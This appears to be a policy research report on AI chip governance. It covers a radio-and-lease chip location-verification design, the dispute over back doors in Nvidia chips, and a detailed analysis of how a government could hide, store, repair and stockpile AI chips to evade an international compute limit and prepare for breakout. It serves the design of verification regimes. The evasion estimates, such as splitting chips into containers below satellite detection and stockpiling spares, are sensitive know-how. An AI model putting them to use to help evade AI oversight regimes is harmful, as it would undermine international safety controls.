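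2. The chip returns an encrypted reply that includes its identity and the cell it is connected to.
3. The regulator checks the reply, how long it took, and the phone company's record of where the chip is connected.
4. If everything matches, the regulator sends a signed lease that lets the chip compute for a short time.
5. If no new lease arrives before the old one expires, the chip stops until it passes another check.

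The radio is inside the package because sending the signal through the owner's server would give the owner more chances to interfere and make the timing less exact. In simulations, reply times varied by only 2.6 milliseconds. Reply times over ordinary 5G varied more than ten times as much. By the formula above, a variation of 2.6 milliseconds could hide about 260 km of fiber, and the system rejected every reply that came over a 300 km relay.

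An earlier design, PowerCATS, sent its signals over power lines and erased a key when a chip failed a check, permanently disabling the chip. Even with the new design, about one reply in a thousand from an honest chip arrives too late, so Rajaraman and colleagues replaced erasure with leases. An honest chip that misses a check pauses for at most one lease period. The system flags a chip as suspicious only after it misses nine checks in a thousand. If misses were independent, an honest chip would reach that threshold in about one in a million sets of a thousand checks.

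So far this exists only as a simulation with one device per cell. It assumes that nobody can open the package and tamper with the lock, which a determined government would try to do. It also wouldn't work on chips already in China, because a software update can't add a radio and a lock to a finished H100. Even if Nvidia adopted the idea now, smugglers would still have years of older chips to trade.

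### The back-door dispute

The possibility of remote control has already caused trouble for Nvidia's lawful business in China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that American experts, whom it did not name, had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies. It offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained either.

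Nvidia denied it. A few days later, the company said in a public statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. Its main argument was that hackers could also find and use a secret way into a chip. Nvidia repeated the denial when it announced its monitoring software that December.

Supporters of location checks can reply that a check need not disable anything. Signing a random number reveals a chip's identity and rough distance but doesn't let anyone switch the chip off. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's statement for the same reason, and Nvidia publishes the agent's code, so anyone can inspect it.

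That answers the kill-switch objection, but a location check in firmware still carries other security risks. It adds a network connection to a valuable machine, along with new code that can have bugs. Customers also can't easily confirm that firmware does only what the maker says, because most of its code isn't public. These risks seem manageable, since data centers already run a lot of such firmware and connect much of their equipment to networks.

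The security objection is much stronger against licence-dependent chips. In Rajaraman and colleagues' design, a chip that loses its radio link stops when its lease runs out. Someone with a jammer outside a data center might therefore be able to stop its chips, and so might someone who stole the key that signs the leases. Hospitals and banks that depended on the chips would stop too. Longer leases would make an outage less damaging but would also let a smuggled chip run longer.

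China's objection covers tracking as well as remote shutdown. A Chinese company may not want an American agency to know where its computers are, even if the agency can't turn them off. Requiring location checks on legally sold chips could therefore push some Chinese customers toward domestic chips, or toward older gray-market Nvidia chips without the checks.

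## Would chips hidden from an international limit be as easy to run?

Several research groups have proposed that governments agree to limit AI computing, usually because they think very advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A government that signed such an agreement could hide some chips from inspectors, then use them secretly or save them for a sudden push past the limit, known in arms control as breakout. How much warning other governments got would depend partly on how many hidden chips still worked and how quickly their owner could get them running.

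For the first few years, hidden chips would probably be about as easy to run as smuggled chips are in China today, and then gradually become harder to run. No international limit exists, so this is mostly inference from the gray market and from what the proposals would require.

### What the proposals say about undeclared chips

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, officials would verify that it had been decommissioned so that nobody could quietly resell it. Chips might also need regular authorization to keep working, which would make smuggled ones less useful over time. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on satellites, which they say can easily detect undeclared data centers.

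Small sites are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They cite a test in which image-recognition software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried to conceal its chips, inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 of them.

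*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts. DeepSeek's reported Blackwell cluster, equal to perhaps 7,000 to 11,500 H100s, is close to the size below which satellites can't reliably detect a cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten also compare eight proposals for limiting AI and list the measures in each. Their tables have no entry for repair, spare parts or maintenance. But at least one of the eight proposals covers these, so Koopmanschap and Barten probably lost some detail when they grouped similar measures.

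That proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3 needed. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Several provisions concern upkeep:

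- A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.
- Governments can buy broken chips cheaply to make sure nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.
- Investigators watch the repair trade, along with smugglers and informal sellers.
- Any limit on chip production leaves room to replace aging chips but prevents stockpiling.

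Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, a range that includes Epoch AI's median estimate. These would be obvious chips to hide from an international limit, because Nvidia's records list many of them in other countries and their owners already know how to run them without Nvidia's help.

Other researchers also favor tracking the chips themselves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors check random samples of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, though they concede chips already in circulation would be a challenge. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more reliable than looking for secret data centers. One reason is that developers are getting better at training a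 model across several sites, so a government may not need a single large data center.

### Dead chips from declared data centers

The rules on broken chips matter because a country's lawful data centers could become the main source of parts for its hidden ones. Suppose a country declares a million chips and 1% to 9% of them fail permanently each year, the range that seemed most reasonable for China's smuggled chips. It would have 10,000 to 90,000 dead chips a year. If technicians could revive 30% of them, even the low figure would yield 3,000 working chips a year, about as many as DeepSeek reportedly used.

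A government could also exaggerate how many of its chips fail. If it had a million chips and 1% failed each year, it could claim that 9% did and ask for 80,000 more replacements a year than it needed. Inspectors would have trouble using published failure rates to disprove the claim, because those rates vary widely.

The draft treaty's rule would expose this, because the government would have to hand over 90,000 dead chips and would have only 10,000. But inspectors would need to examine the hardware before destroying it, because it could be fake. Smugglers in the Supermicro case allegedly fooled an American official with replica servers, and inspectors couldn't identify a dead chip by having it sign a message. They would also have to check that nobody had already removed the valuable processor and memory package.

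### How a hidden stock differs from the gray market

| In China today | In a hidden stock | Effect on running the chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair shops advertise openly | Vetted technicians work in secret | Slightly harder | Inference from reported repair times |
| Traders sell replacement chips | The supply of new chips stops | Harder each year | Inference from failure rates |
| Anyone can download drivers | The owner relies on saved copies | Little change at first | Evidence that old versions keep working; the rest is inference |
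| Many owners, some of them small | One government | Easier | Inference |
| Many chips run around the clock | Some chips stay in storage | Less wear, but a slower start | Inference; there seems to be no public data on stored AI servers |
| Nvidia withholds help | Nvidia helps inspectors | Little change, but the chips are harder to hide | Inference |

### Repairing chips in secret

A hidden stock of chips would need few repairers. If a government hid 100,000 chips and 9% failed each year, it would have 9,000 to repair annually. At two hours each, repairing them would take about nine full-time technicians.

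Each of the nine technicians could reveal the secret. Baker and colleagues include maintenance staff and suppliers' employees among the people who might report a violation, and Scher and colleagues propose interviewing data-center maintenance workers within days of the treaty taking effect. But training a leading model also takes many researchers. Baker and colleagues count 529 contributors listed in Meta's paper on Llama 3. If the project was close to that size, nine technicians would add little to the risk of a leak.

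Inspectors would presumably start with the repairers they could find. The Shenzhen shops advertise on social media, so a government that sent them its hidden chips would be taking a large risk. Training its own repairers before the agreement began would be safer. Negotiations would probably last long enough for that, since the larger Shenzhen shop moved from gaming cards to AI chips within months.

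Secrecy would also make it harder for technicians to learn from other people's repairs. At the low failure rate, a workshop that looked after 10,000 chips might see only 100 failures a year, far fewer than the Shenzhen shops do. Its technicians would learn slowly unless they had gained experience elsewhere.

### When no new chips arrive

The biggest disadvantage would be the loss of new supply. A Chinese company whose H200 fails today can buy another, though at a high price. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Someone might still steal a few, but the operators of hidden chips could no longer count on regular deliveries.

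The owner could also hide spares in advance. This table shows how many it would need to keep 10,000 chips running for five years, if stored spares don't fail.

| Chips failing each year | No repair | 30% repaired | 70% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| 3% | 1,500 | 1,050 | 450 |
| 9% | 4,500 | 3,150 | 1,350 |

At $40,000 per H100, the worst case in the table adds $180 million to the $400 million cost of a cluster's chips. A company might decide that is too much, but a large government could afford it. The figures assume a constant failure rate, but old chips may well fail faster, so the same plan would be much riskier over ten years than over five.

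Ordinary parts such as fans and capacitors would be a smaller problem, because no AI agreement is likely to ban them. The draft treaty would have inspectors monitor HBM factories, but that would make little difference to repairs, since shops probably can't replace HBM.

Owners today retire old chips partly because better ones keep coming out. The draft treaty would restrict research on faster chips, so a hidden H100 would have the large advantage of going out of date more slowly.

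Better training methods could make the hidden stock more dangerous even as its chips failed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a stock that lost 9% of its chips every year would still become about 2.7 times as useful each year (0.91 × 3). The draft treaty would ban most of the research behind this trend, and the success of that ban would matter far more than the owner's ability to fix broken chips.

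### Old software

Software would cause little trouble at first. A government could save every public driver and firmware file before the agreement began, and ask a lawful customer for restricted files, including Nvidia's full hardware test.

Nvidia could restrict new software more easily than it can today, because under the draft treaty nearly all large groups of chips would be in known buildings. Nvidia could send updates to those buildings and close its public download pages. Owners of hidden chips would then have to keep running software with old bugs or steal the fixes.

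Owners could probably keep hidden chips running for years, especially if a government paid programmers to adapt new AI software to the old drivers. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with important security updates to encourage people to install it, but they acknowledge that owners could refuse. They expect the method to work mainly on individuals rather than governments.

Saved files wouldn't help with future chips that needed regular permission to run, but the Nvidia chips already in China are not known to have such a lock.

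### One government instead of many owners

A government could use its hidden chips more efficiently than China's scattered owners use theirs. It could pool spares and working parts, as any large owner can, and also assign the best engineers from lawful data centers to work on them.

Concealment might force the government to give up some of that advantage by spreading the chips out. Suppose it put 10,000 chips in 100 containers of 100 each. If 9% fail each year and a repair takes a month, each container needs about two spares to have a 95% chance of keeping 100 chips working. That makes about 200 spares, compared with about 90 at a single site. Avoiding satellites this way would therefore take only about 110 extra chips, or roughly 1% of the total.

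Connecting the containers would be harder than maintaining them, because the links would be slow and could attract attention. Scher and Thiergart still warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips might manage a large training run together, so they think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

### Chips in storage

A government saving its chips for breakout wouldn't need to run them until then. Stored chips draw no power and give off no heat, so neither satellites nor electricity records would reveal them. They also avoid the wear of years of heavy use.

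Storage may cause other faults, such as corroded contacts or dried-out thermal paste. The owner could switch on a small batch every year, fix what had failed and estimate the condition of the rest. This would take a few technicians and little electricity.

Getting the servers running again could be fairly quick. If each team rebuilt and tested one eight-GPU server a day, fifty teams could finish enough servers for 10,000 chips in five working weeks. Connecting the servers might add weeks or months if the engineers had never worked together.

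Inspectors might get more warning from the building that houses the chips than from repairs to them. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts and a lot of cooling, and the owner would have to prepare both in advance or take over an existing site. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting places that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has turned them into data centers.

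Once the cluster was running, chip failures might hardly matter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. At a failure rate of 9% a year, only about three of the 1,000 would fail in that time.

Failures matter more for longer runs. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ceiling at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach it, and without repairs or spares about a quarter of them would fail before the run ended. With 100,000 H100s, the run would take about four months, and only about 3% of the chips would fail. Poor upkeep would therefore seriously hinder a government that wanted to train a very large model on a small hidden cluster, but not one that had hidden plenty of chips.

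Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world got rid of its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A hidden stock could shorten that to months. Even if the owner needed six months to repair neglected servers, other governments would have far less warning than they expected.

### When the maker helps inspectors

Nvidia currently refuses to help owners of smuggled chips, but it has no general duty to find them. Under the draft treaty, Nvidia and the server makers would hand over several years of sales records, which inspectors would compare with the chips each country declared. These checks would make hidden chips riskier to own but not harder to run.

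Sabotage is a possible exception. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to sabotage rival AI projects they consider dangerous. Their examples include cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often and attacks on the software that handles faulty GPUs. Such attacks could be much more effective with help from Nvidia, which knows the hardware best and can sign firmware the chips will accept. The attackers would still have to get their code into a cluster that might have no outside connection. If they succeeded, the owner would have far more breakdowns than anyone has reported from China's gray market.

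All of this assumes that the maker would side with the inspectors. The United States could hide Nvidia chips, and China could hide those of Huawei, its leading chip designer. Either government might persuade or force the company to secretly provide engineers, test programs and parts. With that support, the hidden chips would be easier to run than smuggled Nvidia chips are in China today.
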